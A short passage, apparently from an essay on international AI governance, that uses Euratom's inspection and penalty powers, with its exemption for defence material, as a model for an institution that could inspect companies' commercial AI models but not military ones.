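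Governments could also give a joint institution legal powers of its own. In 1957 six European countries created Euratom, a nuclear energy community with both a research centre and an inspectorate. Its treaty lets inspectors into civilian nuclear plants and allows the European Commission to penalise companies directly. In 1990 the Commission placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after a breach of the rules. Euratom's members granted these powers partly because the inspections do not cover material meant for defence. An AI institution on the same terms could inspect companies' commercial models but not those they built for armies.
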